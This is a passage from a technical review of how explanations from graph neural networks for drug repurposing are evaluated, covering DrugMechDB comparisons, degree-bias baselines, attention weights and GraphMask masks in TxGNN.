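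PaGE-Link then learns a mask that favours short paths that avoid nodes with many neighbours. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a customer who bought vanilla cookies. The attribute "vanilla" explains a recommendation of vanilla ice cream better than "grocery", which applies to too many products. This preference is a sensible guide to what people find informative, but it comes from the designers rather than from the trained model. On two non-biomedical graphs, one of citations and one of shopping, PaGE-Link improved the AUROC of explanations by 9–35%, and 79% of responses in a human evaluation preferred its explanations.

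Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *A case-based explainable graph neural network framework for mechanistic drug repositioning*, adapted the idea to drugs. Their model, DBR-X, comes from the laboratory that built DrugMechDB. It makes a prediction in three steps:

1. It finds the 15 drugs most similar to the query drug.
2. It collects the meta-paths, up to three edges long, that connect those drugs to diseases they treat. It then finds every matching path that starts from the query drug, and these paths form a small graph.
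3. An R-GCN, which has no attention, computes embeddings on the small graph. DBR-X ranks diseases by how close their embeddings are to those of the diseases that the similar drugs treat.

The similarity in the first step is crude because it compares only which relations each drug has. A drug with relations (1, 1, 0) and one with (1, 1, 1) have a similarity of 2 / (√2 × √3) = 0.82. Two drugs with the same set of relations have a similarity of 1, even if they share no target.

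To explain a prediction, DBR-X learns a mask that keeps the disease's embedding close to its original value and favours edges on good paths. A good path runs through nodes with a moderate number of neighbours, which avoids both very common nodes and rare ones that may be noise.

For the comparison with DrugMechDB, the researchers gave GNNExplainer, PaGE-Link and PGExplainer the same kind of small graph. PGExplainer trains one network to produce masks for many predictions. DBR-X had the highest AUROC of the four. Its hit rate was almost double the others' and eventually reached 1, while theirs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.4.

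The levelling off is odd, because a method that ranks every edge must reach a hit rate of 1 once K equals the number of edges. Either the plot stops well before that point, or the other methods left many curated edges unranked. PaGE-Link's pruning could leave edges unranked, but GNNExplainer has no pruning step. DBR-X's perfect hit rate presumably counts only the curated edges in its small graph, since its paths have at most three edges and each branch of the imatinib record has five.

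The AUROC comparison is also small, with only 20 samples. If the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.15 across samples, the standard error of the average would be about 0.03. The test of different settings for the moderate-degree preference also used 20 samples. If these were the same 20, the researchers tuned DBR-X on the test data, and the reported advantage is probably too large.

Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues attribute the improvement to the explainer's preference for nodes of moderate degree. This suggests that curated mechanisms tend to run through moderately connected nodes, but it is much weaker evidence that the R-GCN relied on those mechanisms, since the preference is part of the explainer. Ranking edges by this preference alone, without a trained model, would show how much the mask learning adds.

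The DBR-X researchers tested faithfulness separately by removing 10% of the edges at a time and measuring how far the disease's embedding moved. It moved further when the removed edges had the largest mask values. PaGE-Link showed a similar but weaker pattern, and the other two methods' curves were flatter. However, the published curves cover only about the top fifth of the edges, because they show 50 windows that each start 0.2% further down the ranking. When the researchers added random edges to the graph, the new masks correlated with the originals at about 0.85 for DBR-X and about 0.75 for PaGE-Link.

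They also compared the genes on the highest-ranked paths with those on the lowest-ranked paths, which most case studies don't do. Genes on the highest-ranked paths were more strongly associated with relevant biological processes.

An edge mask still omits the signs that curators record, such as whether a drug activates or inhibits its target. DBR-X predicted the calcium channel blocker aranidipine as a treatment for Timothy syndrome, a rare heart disorder, linking the two through a channel involved in the electrical activity of the atrioventricular node. The researchers suggest that the drug could help prevent atrioventricular block, in which signals fail to pass through that node. But calcium currents help carry those signals, so the drug could plausibly make the condition worse, and the mask would highlight the same edges in either case.

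### Scoring one path at a time

*Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks* (Perdomo-Quinteiro, Guney and Belmonte-Hernández, 2026) presents XAIPath, a method that uses no masks. XAIPath lists all paths between a drug and a disease up to a chosen length, runs the trained model on each path as if it were the whole graph, and ranks the paths by the resulting scores. The model is GraphSAGE, which has no attention. The graph, NeDRex, has 413,212 nodes and 8,778,843 edges.

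This is an extreme insertion test. The model has to score a graph of about four nodes after training on one with hundreds of thousands, so the problem of graphs unlike the training data is especially serious.

The researchers selected 464 short entries from the 4,846 in DrugMechDB and applied the method to 341 of them. NeDRex contained only 82 of the curated paths. The table gives the share of pairs for which the curated path ranked first or in the top ten. The last two columns repeat the comparison on the 62 pairs that all three versions could score.

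| Version | Pairs | First | Top ten | First, same 62 | Top ten, same 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All paths | 82 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Without nodes that have over 1,000 neighbours | 80 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Also grouping similar paths | 62 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

The rise from 0.52 to 0.71 comes almost entirely from the loss of 20 of the 82 pairs, although Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues attribute it to better ranking. The simplest version ranked the curated path first for about 43 of the 82 pairs (0.52). On the 62 pairs that remained, it already scored 0.70, which is also about 43 pairs, so it had failed on nearly all of the 20 that dropped out. Grouping similar paths made the method almost four times faster but hardly improved the ranking.

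Even so, 0.52 is a good result. The researchers found 33 paths of length four between diabetes and the drug albiglutide. A random ranking of those paths would put the right one first 3% of the time and in the top ten 30% of the time. Other pairs will have different numbers of paths, so these percentages are only a rough guide to chance.

The researchers also had to change the entries to fit NeDRex, which links diseases to genes rather than proteins. They inserted genes where necessary and removed biological processes and anatomical structures that they could not replace. A path from drug to protein to process to disease could become one from drug to protein to gene to disease. The protein and the gene are nearly the same thing here, so the new path is close to a two-link path, which is too short under DrugMechDB's guide. Success on such entries mostly means finding a drug target that is also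 a known disease gene.

For new predictions, the top paths were often quite different. One linked two chemically similar drugs, and another linked two drugs that treated the same condition. These are reasonable arguments by analogy, but they do not describe how a drug works. The researchers found no biological or logical basis for the path between capecitabine, a cancer drug, and Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

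To test faithfulness, they deleted the top path for each drug-disease pair, about three edges, and the model's AUROC fell from 0.991 to 0.945. They did not compare this with deleting three other edges near the same drug and disease. For the top ten malaria drugs, the score fell by 0.05% to 14.12%, so at least one prediction barely depended on its top path.

### A model that predicts from paths

A standard encoder computes one embedding per node, so an explainer has to work out afterwards which paths mattered. BioPathNet, which Hu, Oleshko and colleagues, in *Enhancing link prediction in biomedical knowledge graphs with BioPathNet*, describe, instead computes an embedding for each pair of nodes. In simplified form, the embedding is

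h(u, v) = sum over paths from u to v of (product of the edge values along the path).

Suppose the edges from fluvoxamine to the serotonin transporter and from there to OCD have values of 2 and 3, and the edges of a second path, through CYP2D6 and paroxetine, have values of 1, 1 and 2. Multiplying the values along each path gives contributions of 6 and 2, so the first path supplies three quarters of the total. The real model applies nonlinear functions between steps, so its path contributions are not exact shares. Hu and colleagues rank paths by the gradient of the prediction with respect to each path.

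This design is accurate. In tests on PrimeKG with all known treatments for the test diseases hidden, BioPathNet beat TxGNN at predicting indications in all five disease areas, by 5.9 to 22.6 percentage points of AUPRC. It also clearly outperformed HGT, which uses attention.

The evidence on its explanations comes from statistical summaries and case studies, not scores against DrugMechDB. For each disease area, Hu and colleagues took 50 top predictions that recurred in at least three of five seeds and collected the ten most influential paths for each prediction. Drugs and diseases were the most influential node types on these paths, ahead of genes and phenotypes, so the model seems to rely heavily on similar drugs and similar diseases.

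The genes on the paths were strongly associated with the right diseases in DisGeNET, a database of gene–disease links. However, DisGeNET is one of PrimeKG's sources, so a path that reaches a disease through a gene recorded for that disease will tend to produce this result whether or not the model has learned anything. Random paths between the same drugs and diseases would have been a fair control.

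The top path in one case study includes a mechanism. It runs from acute lymphoblastic leukaemia through related leukaemias to the gene BCR, and then to bosutinib, a drug that blocks BCR-ABL. The last step links the drug to its actual target, while most of the earlier steps connect similar diseases.

Another experiment removed whole relations from the graph. Removing all edges between proteins and biological processes had no noticeable effect on predicted indications for cancers and related diseases, even though links from proteins to biological processes are the most common type of connection in DrugMechDB. The model may have obtained the same information from other edges, but its accuracy did not depend on these edges.

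### Attention weights remain almost untested

None of these results involves attention weights. DBR-X's scores come from edge masks on an R-GCN, XAIPath's from running GraphSAGE on single paths, and BioPathNet's from gradients over paths. No published study appears to have compared the attention weights of a drug–disease model with DrugMechDB.

The closest comparison is in the drGT study of cancer drugs, where Inoue and colleagues checked attention against drug targets from DrugBank. For the kinase inhibitors in one figure, each drug's five highest-attention genes included 61 of 85 known targets (72%), compared with 37% across all drugs. But the figure includes only drugs named alongside a gene in at least one abstract, and the model's input already contained the known targets as edges. The comparison also covers only drug targets, which are the first step of a mechanism.

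*Biological Pathway Informed Models with Graph Attention Networks (GATs)* (2025) reports a much smaller test without that problem. The model learned from measurements of gene activity over time, starting from a graph that connected every gene to every other. Its attention weights could be negative, unlike softmax weights, and they had the correct sign for all five interactions in a known pathway around p53, a protein that protects against cancer. Five random signs would all be correct one time in 32. The result suggests that attention can recover a mechanism when the data come from that mechanism and there are few genes to choose from, but a biomedical knowledge graph with millions of edges meets neither condition.

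Standard attention weights would also be at a disadvantage in a comparison with DrugMechDB, because the weights around a drug are the same for every disease. The database has about three diseases per drug, and under the guide, curators are supposed to record what differs between them.

### Why a correct explanation can lose marks

Many curated edges are missing from the graphs that models use. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues compared DrugMechDB with MechRepoNet, a graph that combines 18 data sources. Of the 10,184 distinct associations in DrugMechDB, 2,924 (29%) were also in MechRepoNet. The overlap was 61% for edges between drugs and proteins but 0.4% for edges between two biological processes. The imatinib record has two edges between biological processes, both starting at Rho signalling, and a graph like MechRepoNet would probably lack them.

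Curated mechanisms can be hard to find even in a large graph. In *KGML-xDTD*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2023) searched a graph with 18 million edges for three-edge paths whose nodes all appeared in the matching DrugMechDB entry. They found such a path for only 472 of 3,327 drug–disease pairs (14%). They suggest that missing edges and mismatched names between databases are likely reasons. Studies that score only the pairs with a matching path therefore over-represent simple, well-documented mechanisms.

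Scoring every other edge as wrong causes the opposite problem, because a true edge may be absent from the curated path. *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to search a graph for mechanisms, and 44% of the proposed edges matched DrugMechDB. Counting only edges between curated nodes raised the share to 86%. For complete paths, precision was 27% with all nodes and 84% with only curated nodes. The lower figures include valid but unrecorded steps as errors, while the higher ones exclude most opportunities to make a real error. The true accuracy is probably in between, and DrugMechDB alone is not enough to narrow it down.

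DrugMechDB's curated mechanism for imatinib omits several proteins linked to the drug. A comment on the record notes that imatinib also acts on other proteins. *ComPath's Imatinib and Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* lists 21 genes for a pathway map of the same drug and disease. These include KIT and PDGFRA, which encode two of those other targets, and ABCB1 and ABCG2, whose proteins pump drugs out of cells. A model that highlighted ABCB1 would therefore be wrong according to DrugMechDB but right according to this list, because the two resources differ in what they include.

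The preferred type of path also depends on the graph. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) applied one path-finding method to several graphs. The method favoured paths through side effects in Hetionet and paths through genes in Oregano. In PrimeKG, many paths consisted only of drugs, diseases and the indications between them. In Hetionet, the method found an average of 12 relevant paths per prediction, most of which would be marked wrong if the answer key had only one path for each drug-disease pair.

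Relation names also cause disagreement. *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (2025) counts 66 relationship labels in DrugMechDB, none with a formal definition. Requiring labels to match exactly could reject an edge that connects the right two nodes, while matching them loosely could accept an edge with the opposite effect.

Overlap between the training data and the curated mechanisms can instead inflate agreement. Ma and colleagues trained their model with 396,705 examples of good paths, built partly from DrugBank's drug–target links. DrugBank is also the main source for DrugMechDB's curators. The model could therefore score well by reproducing DrugBank, although the test paths came from another database.

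The same concern applies more weakly to any graph that includes DrugBank or the other databases the curators used. DrugMechDB also consists mainly of established treatments, many of which are probably edges in the training graphs. A fair test would hide both the treatment and the data behind its curated path during training. But the explanations that matter most in drug repurposing are for uses not yet established, and those have no entry to check against.

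## Simpler signals that can pass for mechanism

Comparing an explanation with a mechanism database can show that the explanation misses the known biology, but not what the model used instead. The model may have used a shortcut, a pattern that helps predict the right answer but doesn't reflect how the drug works. An explanation that reveals the shortcut is faithful to the model but doesn't help a biologist understand the mechanism.

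*KG-bench* (Wei, Sasi et al., 2026) trained six graph networks to predict drug–disease links and applied GNNExplainer to one that uses attention. Removing the 20% of nodes with the highest importance lowered the model's performance by 0.136, compared with 0.051 for random nodes, so the explanations were reasonably faithful to the model. But the most important nodes were therapeutic areas, such as infectious diseases, and drug types, such as antibodies, with an average importance of about 0.6, compared with 0.39 for genes. The fact that a drug is an antibody may help a model predict what it treats, but it does not explain how the drug works.

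Those nodes are also hubs, with very many edges, because the graph has only 9 drug types for 1,926 drugs and 24 therapeutic areas for 9,336 diseases. Wei and colleagues report almost no correlation (0.044) between importance and the number of edges, but if this is a rank correlation, 33 hubs among 13,004 nodes would hardly affect it.

### How far degree alone predicts edges

A node's degree is its number of edges. Zietz, Himmelstein and colleagues (2024), in *The probability of edge existence due to node degree*, measured how well degree predicts edges in Hetionet, a biomedical graph with 47,031 nodes and 24 relations. They treated each relation as a separate network. For a relation with m edges, they approximate the probability of an edge between nodes with degrees u and v as

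P = uv / √((uv)² + (m − u − v + 1)²).

Hetionet has 755 "drug treats disease" edges. For a drug with 10 known uses and a disease with 20 known drugs, the product uv is 200 and the formula gives 0.27. For a drug with one known use and a disease with two known drugs, it gives 0.0027. The first pair is a hundred times as likely to be linked, although the formula uses no pharmacological information.

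Zietz and colleagues tested a more exact version of this probability on 20 relations, and degree alone reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 on 17 of them. That test favored degree, because the degrees came from the same edges being predicted. When they hid 30% of the edges and predicted those from the rest, degree still scored above 0.9 on 14 relations. Without a degree baseline on the same data, we can't tell how much of the accuracy in Hu and colleagues' 2025 benchmark reflects more than counting edges.

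Trained models learn this signal. In *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, Bonner, Kirik and colleagues (2021) ranked genes for each of Hetionet's 137 diseases using TransE, which learns an embedding for every node without message passing. Genes with more edges scored higher for every disease. The pattern also appeared with four other embedding models, on two other graphs, and when ranking drugs for a disease.

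The gene UBC, which encodes a protein tag that marks other proteins for breakdown, ranked in the top 100 for all 137 diseases. It has nearly 10,000 edges in Hetionet, but only one of them connects it to a disease. Bonner and colleagues replaced UBC's neighbours with random ones of the same type and retrained the model, and UBC's rank improved for all four diseases tested. They also added random edges to the gene ranked last for breast cancer, which originally had a single edge, and it became one of the top candidates.

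An explanation of UBC's score for melanoma could list UBC's real neighbours and cite real publications about them, even though the retraining experiment shows that those particular neighbours hardly mattered to the score.

Attention models might behave differently, partly because weights that sum to one hide how many neighbours a node has. But high-degree nodes appear in more training examples, and other parts of the model can still learn from that.

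### Comparing the graph with shuffled copies

Degree-preserving shuffling separates the effect of degree from the effect of particular connections. Suppose a graph links fluvoxamine to the serotonin transporter and ibuprofen to COX. A swap would link fluvoxamine to COX and ibuprofen to the transporter. Each drug still has one target and each protein still has one drug, but the path from fluvoxamine through the transporter to OCD is gone. If each relation is shuffled separately, every node keeps its degree in every relation, but many swaps remove most of the biological information in the connections.

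In *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing*, Himmelstein, Lizee and colleagues (2017) compared Hetionet with five shuffled copies. For each meta-path between drugs and diseases, they added up the weights of the matching paths, which are lower for paths through hubs. A path's weight is the product of the degrees along it, raised to the power −0.4. If the degrees are 2, 20, 5 and 10, where 20 is the number of drugs that bind a protein, the product is 2,000 and the weight is 0.048. Replacing that protein with an enzyme that 500 drugs bind lowers the weight to 0.013.

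They then measured how well the totals separated treatments from other drug–disease pairs. In this simplified example, the same five pairs have invented path totals in the real graph and in one shuffled copy:

| Pair | Real graph | Shuffled graph |
|---|---|---|
| treatment A | 5 | 4 |
| treatment B | 3 | 1 |
| non-treatment C | 4 | 3 |
| non-treatment D | 1 | 2 |
| non-treatment E | 0 | 0 |

Of the six possible pairs of a treatment and a non-treatment, the treatment has the higher total in five in the real graph and four in the shuffled graph, so the AUROCs are 0.83 and 0.67. The difference of 0.17 comes from the actual connections and is half of the real graph's improvement over chance. Degree accounts for the other half.

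Of 1,206 meta-paths, 709 had a significant difference in AUROC between the real and shuffled graphs. These are some of the differences, in percentage points:

| Meta-path from drug to disease | Difference |
|---|---|
| same drug class as a drug that treats the disease | 23.3 |
| chemically similar to a drug that treats the disease | 22.8 |
| binds the same protein as a drug that treats the disease | 21.7 |
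| binds a protein whose gene is associated with the disease | 14.5 |
| shares a side effect with a drug that treats the disease | 14.0 |
| binds a protein that shares a biological process with a disease gene | 4.9 |

The three largest differences are all for meta-paths that run through other drugs. The meta-path through a biological process looks more like a DrugMechDB entry, but it predicts treatments much worse. So even after accounting for degree, analogy with existing treatments is a stronger signal than anything resembling a mechanism.

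The shuffling control also doesn't remove shared enzymes. Himmelstein and colleagues examined the paths behind their top 100 drugs for epilepsy. GABA receptors contributed 15.3% of the total support, which makes sense for drugs that suppress seizures. Cytochrome P450 enzymes, the family that includes CYP2D6 and CYP3A4, came second with 5.6%, ahead of the sodium channel that many epilepsy drugs block. Shuffling destroys the specific connection through a shared enzyme just as it destroys one through a shared target, so the enzyme connection passes the control even though it doesn't explain how the drugs treat epilepsy.

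*Hetnet connectivity search provides rapid insights* adapts the idea to single pairs of nodes. Its method looks for types of path that are more common between two nodes than their degrees would predict. The method needs no list of known treatments, so someone could use it to check whether a path highlighted for fluvoxamine and OCD is unusual.

### Attention models trained on shuffled treatments

Two studies from 2026 shuffled the treatment edges before training attention models. Wei and colleagues did not shuffle the test set, which contained real drug–disease links added to the database later. GAT's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.48, which is no better than guessing, and the other five networks fell by about as much. The number of treatments each drug and disease had was therefore not enough to predict the new links.

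Degree still influenced the scores. In the attention model that Wei and colleagues studied further, a pair's score had a rank correlation of 0.57 with how often its drug and disease appeared in training. A model can give higher scores to well-connected drugs and diseases overall and still depend on specific connections to pick the right pairs.

Brière, Stosskopf and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage*, used a typed model that applies attention within each relation and adds up the results. They shuffled the treatments before splitting them into training and test sets, so the hidden treatments the model had to predict were also meaningless. On BioKG, a graph with 17 relations, the model's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.43 to 0.22. The score of a similar network without attention, which takes the largest value among the neighbours' messages, fell only from 0.54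 to 0.50.

Brière and colleagues found no evidence that degree alone drives the predictions, and suggest that the shuffled graph may have kept other useful structure. That is reasonable, but the attention model must still have used some shortcut, whether degree or something else, because it kept about half its score on treatments with no biology behind them. On ShepherdKG, a graph derived from PrimeKG, the model predicted treatments so poorly to begin with that the test was uninformative.

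### Applying the control to attention weights

These experiments measure accuracy, but the same shuffled graphs could provide a baseline for the attention weights. Researchers would train the model on the real graph and on several shuffled copies, with several seeds each, and compare the weights.

The edge between fluvoxamine and the serotonin transporter will usually be missing from a shuffled copy. Zietz and colleagues' solution for edge prediction, which they call degree grouping, would work here too. It treats all pairs with the same two degrees as interchangeable. If fluvoxamine binds two proteins and 20 drugs bind the transporter, the baseline is the average weight on every shuffled edge between a drug with two proteins and a protein with 20 drugs. With invented numbers, the result might be:

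| Edge to fluvoxamine | Weight in the real graph | Average for the same degrees, shuffled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CYP2D6 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| serotonin transporter | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

CYP2D6 has the larger weight, but a randomly chosen protein with as many edges would get nearly the same weight. Only the transporter's weight is higher than expected from its number of edges. Each drug has as many neighbours in the shuffled graphs as in the real one, so the comparison also accounts for the weights having to sum to one.

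Shuffling every relation shows what weights a model learns from degrees and node features alone, while shuffling only the drug–protein edges keeps the real treatments and shows whether it matters which proteins each drug binds. An edge whose weight exceeds either baseline still needs a deletion test, and it could still lead to a shared enzyme.

A weight that does not beat its baseline may still reflect mechanism. Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim (2026), in *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, point out that some hubs, such as the cancer-related proteins p53 and AKT, are central to cell survival. They recommend comparing explanations with degree-matched random graphs, but do not make this comparison in their review.

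### Well-studied genes and drugs

A gene can have a high degree because it does a lot in the body or because many people have studied it. Suppose two genes each contribute to ten diseases, but researchers have found eight of the links for the first gene and only one for the second. The graph includes only the links they found. Degree-preserving shuffling keeps each gene's number of edges, so it cannot show that the difference comes from research effort.

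Zietz and colleagues tested this by comparing STRING, a protein interaction network that draws partly on published articles, with a network from experiments that systematically screened large numbers of proteins. Degrees from STRING predicted STRING's edges with an AUROC of 0.80 but predicted the systematic network's edges no better than chance. Much of what degree captures in STRING therefore seems to depend on how people collected the data.

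Agreement with DrugMechDB doesn't rule out this bias. Its curators can record only mechanisms that someone has already studied, so an explainer that favours well-studied proteins would have an advantage there too. Allemailem and colleagues consider popularity in the literature the hardest shortcut to correct afterwards, because correcting it requires evidence from outside the literature, such as systematic laboratory screens.

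The problem is most serious for rare diseases, which most need new treatments. Brière and colleagues tested their models on rare-disease treatments from the Orphanet database. On BioKG, the attention model's mean reciprocal rank dropped from 0.43 for ordinary test treatments to 0.006 for these. The drugs and diseases in the rare-disease set had fewer edges than those in the ordinary test set on all three graphs, which may partly explain the drop. The model still produces attention weights for these drugs, but they would explain predictions that are little better than guesses.

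### Genes that are active together

Two genes are co-expressed if their activity rises and falls together. This can happen because one regulates the other or because a third gene regulates both. In the second case, switching off one of the pair would leave the other unchanged.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested whether attention can distinguish these cases. The study examined Geneformer and scGPT, two Transformers trained on gene activity in tens of millions of individual cells. They take the genes active in a cell as input, without a graph of known relationships, and attention can connect any two of those genes. Researchers have used the attention weights to map which genes regulate which.

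The evaluation comprised 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests. Its main data came from experiments that used CRISPR to reduce the activity of one gene at a time. For each of 280 targeted genes in K562, a leukaemia cell line, Kendiukhov scored about 2,000 other genes by their attention link to it in Geneformer. The AUROC measures how well these scores ranked genes that changed above genes that did not. The same tests on RPE1, a retinal cell line, covered more than 1,100 targeted genes.

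| Score for a possible responding gene | K562 | RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| attention link to the reduced gene | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| correlation with the reduced gene | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| how much the responding gene's activity varies | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| three measures of the responding gene, combined | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| change after adding attention to the three | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In K562 cells, attention did no better than a simple correlation. A layer chosen by cross-validation reached 0.743, but that advantage reversed in experiments that increased gene activity instead of reducing it.

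Comparing attention with the responding gene's own properties is more revealing than comparing it with correlation. The gene's average activity, its variability, and how often it shows no activity easily outperformed attention, and adding attention to these measures brought no improvement. The measures do not depend on which gene the experimenters reduced, so they give the same ranking for every experiment, much as UBC ranks highly for every disease.

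"Co-expression" therefore does not quite describe what attention captured. Two scores with equal AUROCs can rank genes differently, and in RPE1 attention clearly outperformed correlation. Kendiukhov concludes that attention did better there because it was a better proxy for the properties of individual genes.

Attention partly matched TRRUST, a database of known regulatory links, with an AUROC of 0.66 in K562. A baseline that preserved only degree reached 0.63, and controlling for the genes' activity levels lowered attention's AUROC to 0.54. In another analysis in the same paper, 97% of the match remained after this kind of correction, and the main text does not reconcile the two results.

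The evidence from switching off attention heads is weaker. Removing the 50 heads that best matched TRRUST barely changed the AUROC (0.704 to 0.701), while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads have no causal role. But the baseline of 0.704 is the score from layer 13, and the strongest match with TRRUST was in layer 15. If the AUROC always came from layer 13's attention, changes in later layers could not have affected it. This would also explain why removing every head in layer 14 left the score exactly the same.

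Kendiukhov acknowledges that no positive control showed that the tests could detect real regulation if attention contained it. A gene's activity can also change because of indirect effects, so the experiments do not identify direct regulation.

An analysis that went beyond attention found a similar result. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) separated the two models' internal activity into features. Many matched known pathways or groups of co-expressed genes, but few responded specifically when experimenters perturbed a gene (reported specificity 6.2%).

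### From gene Transformers to typed graphs

The finding about co-expression applies only partly to models trained on PrimeKG. Geneformer must infer relationships from gene expression data, whereas these models receive them as edges. Their attention can give a recorded drug target a high or low weight, but it cannot treat two co-expressed genes as a regulatory pair unless the graph links them. The training tasks also differ, because neither gene model was trained to predict treatments.

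The risk is greater where the graph contains activity data. In drGAT's graph, two genes active in the same cell lines share many neighbours. PrimeKG's protein–tissue edges can likewise make two proteins look similar because they occur in the same tissues, even if neither affects the other.

Kendiukhov's method applies here better than the result does. Researchers could predict which proteins around a drug belong to its DrugMechDB entry, using only each protein's degree and number of publications. They could then add the attention weights and see whether the predictions improve on drugs left out of the fitting. If they don't, the weights add no information about the mechanism beyond what degree and publication count already provide.

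### Three demands on an explanation

Allemailem and colleagues say that explanations on biological graphs should preserve the types of nodes and relations, support reasoning over several edges, and agree with evidence the model did not see in training. They conclude that none of the methods they reviewed has yet been shown to meet all three criteria consistently.

It is hard to show that attention weights reflect mechanism because merged relations can hide what an edge means, the weights cover one layer at a time, and most of the published agreement with biology comes from literature searches or from databases that overlap with the training data.

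The conclusion rests more on a lack of demonstrations than on failed tests. Allemailem and colleagues chose studies selectively and did not rerun any models. They propose a six-item checklist for reporting explanations, which covers the choice of method, faithfulness, stability, agreement with outside evidence, sensitivity to degree and other biases, and the experiment that should come next. They tried the checklist only on published accounts of three models, including TxGNN, so nobody knows yet whether explanations that satisfy it are more likely to be confirmed by experiments.

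## Tests with experts and in the laboratory

All five researchers who developed the attention-based DrugExplorer in 2021 later worked on TxGNN, whose encoder averages messages within each relation instead of using attention. TxGNN's explanations come from edge masks that GraphMask learns after training. In 2021, Wang and colleagues had listed GraphMask among the explainers whose output was too vague or hard to turn into testable hypotheses.

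Huang and colleagues object to attention in the step where TxGNN supplements a disease's embedding with those of similar diseases, but not in the encoder. They write that learned attention relied too much on the original embedding when a disease was well documented, so they combine the embeddings with a fixed formula.

### How GraphMask chooses edges

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, introduced GraphMask for graph networks that process text. Every edge in every layer gets a gate z, which is either 1 or 0, and the message m becomes

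m′ = z · m + (1 − z) · b,

where b is a learned baseline. An open gate leaves the message unchanged, and a closed gate replaces it with b.

When a model averages messages from neighbours, it matters whether a message is replaced with a baseline or deleted. Suppose two neighbours send the messages 3 and 1, which average 2. Deleting the second message raises the average to 3, even if that neighbour's only contribution was to be counted in the average. Replacing the message with a baseline of 1 leaves the average at 2.

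A small neural network sets each gate from the embeddings of the two nodes and the message between them. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the model's output within a set tolerance of the original. The network learns from many examples and then explains new ones, whereas GNNExplainer fits a separate mask to each prediction.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues tested the difference on star-shaped graphs with 6 to 12 coloured edges. An R-GCN had to decide whether one colour was more common than another, and it was always right. It must therefore have counted both colours, so a faithful explanation keeps every edge of those two colours and drops the rest. These are the results, in per cent:

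| Method | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, trained across examples | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Suppose a model must decide whether a graph has more black edges than blue ones. If the graph has five black edges and three blue ones, a mask that keeps only one black edge still gives the right answer, because one is more than zero. Schlichtkrull and colleagues call this problem with masks fitted to single examples hindsight bias. In a drug graph, a shared target and a shared enzyme might both support a prediction, and a mask fitted to that prediction alone could keep either one and drop the other.

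The same seems to happen in real models. Removing the bottom layer of a three-layer question-answering network lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer, but GNNExplainer gave the bottom layer only 4.3% of the total importance. GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, about half of them in the bottom layer, and accuracy fell by 0.4%.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to attention. A network for analysing sentences multiplied each message by a learned number between 0 and 1. Dropping the messages with unusually small multipliers removed 42% of the edges and lowered the F-score by 16.1%. GraphMask removed at least 84% of the messages from two versions of the network, and the F-score fell by less than 1%. Small multipliers were therefore a poor guide to which messages the network could do without. The result applies to softmax weights only by analogy, because these multipliers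 don't have to sum to one.

### What the masks show about TxGNN

TxGNN has a separate gate network for each relation. The network produces a score between 0 and 1 for each edge, and edges above 0.5 stay open. Huang and colleagues then measured performance with different sets of edges:

| Edges kept | Share of all edges | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| all | 100% | 0.890 |
| scores above 0.5 | 14.9% | 0.886 |
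| scores below 0.5 | 85.1% | 0.628 |

This is good evidence that TxGNN's predictions depend on the high-scoring edges as a group. GraphMask is trained to keep the loss in performance small when only those edges remain, so the drop to 0.628 when they are removed is more informative. If the test set had one false pair for every true one, guessing would score about 0.5, and the low-scoring edges would preserve only a third of the model's improvement over guessing.

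The drop still needs to be compared with a baseline of random edges matched by relation, because the high-scoring set might, for example, contain most of the recorded treatments.

The group is also large, at about 1.2 million edges, or 14.9% of those in TxGNN's graph. An expert looking at one prediction sees only a few short paths, and the AUPRC does not show whether the prediction depends on them.

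In the published formula, the edge scores are also not specific to the prediction, because the gate takes the messages of the two nodes as input but not the drug and disease that the model is scoring. The edge between fluvoxamine and CYP2D6 would have the same score whether the prediction concerned OCD or pain, and whether it was an indication or a contraindication. Only the selection of paths would change. Attention weights in a standard encoder have the same limit. The question-answering network avoided it by adding the question to every node's embedding.

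The printed formula also has GAT's additive form, so within one relation and layer, two proteins would be ranked in the same order for every drug connected to both. An extra hidden layer in the gate network would remove this restriction, and the software may well have one that the formula omits.

Finally, part of each prediction lies outside the mask. The share of a disease's final embedding that comes from similar diseases is

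c = 0.7 · exp(−0.7n) + 0.2,

where n measures how many edges the disease has. With one edge the share is 55%, and with ten it is 20%. TxGNN finds similar diseases by counting shared genes, phenotypes, exposures and related diseases, a step that uses no messages. A mask on messages therefore can't show which shared neighbours made two diseases similar, and this matters most for rare diseases, where the borrowed share is largest.

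### Twelve experts and sixteen predictions

Huang and colleagues showed TxGNN's predictions to five practising physicians, five clinical researchers and two medical students who had worked as pharmacists. Each participant judged 16 drug–disease predictions, 12 of them correct, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Participants saw some predictions with path explanations and others with only the model's confidence score. The researchers randomised the order and balanced the two conditions across participants and tasks.

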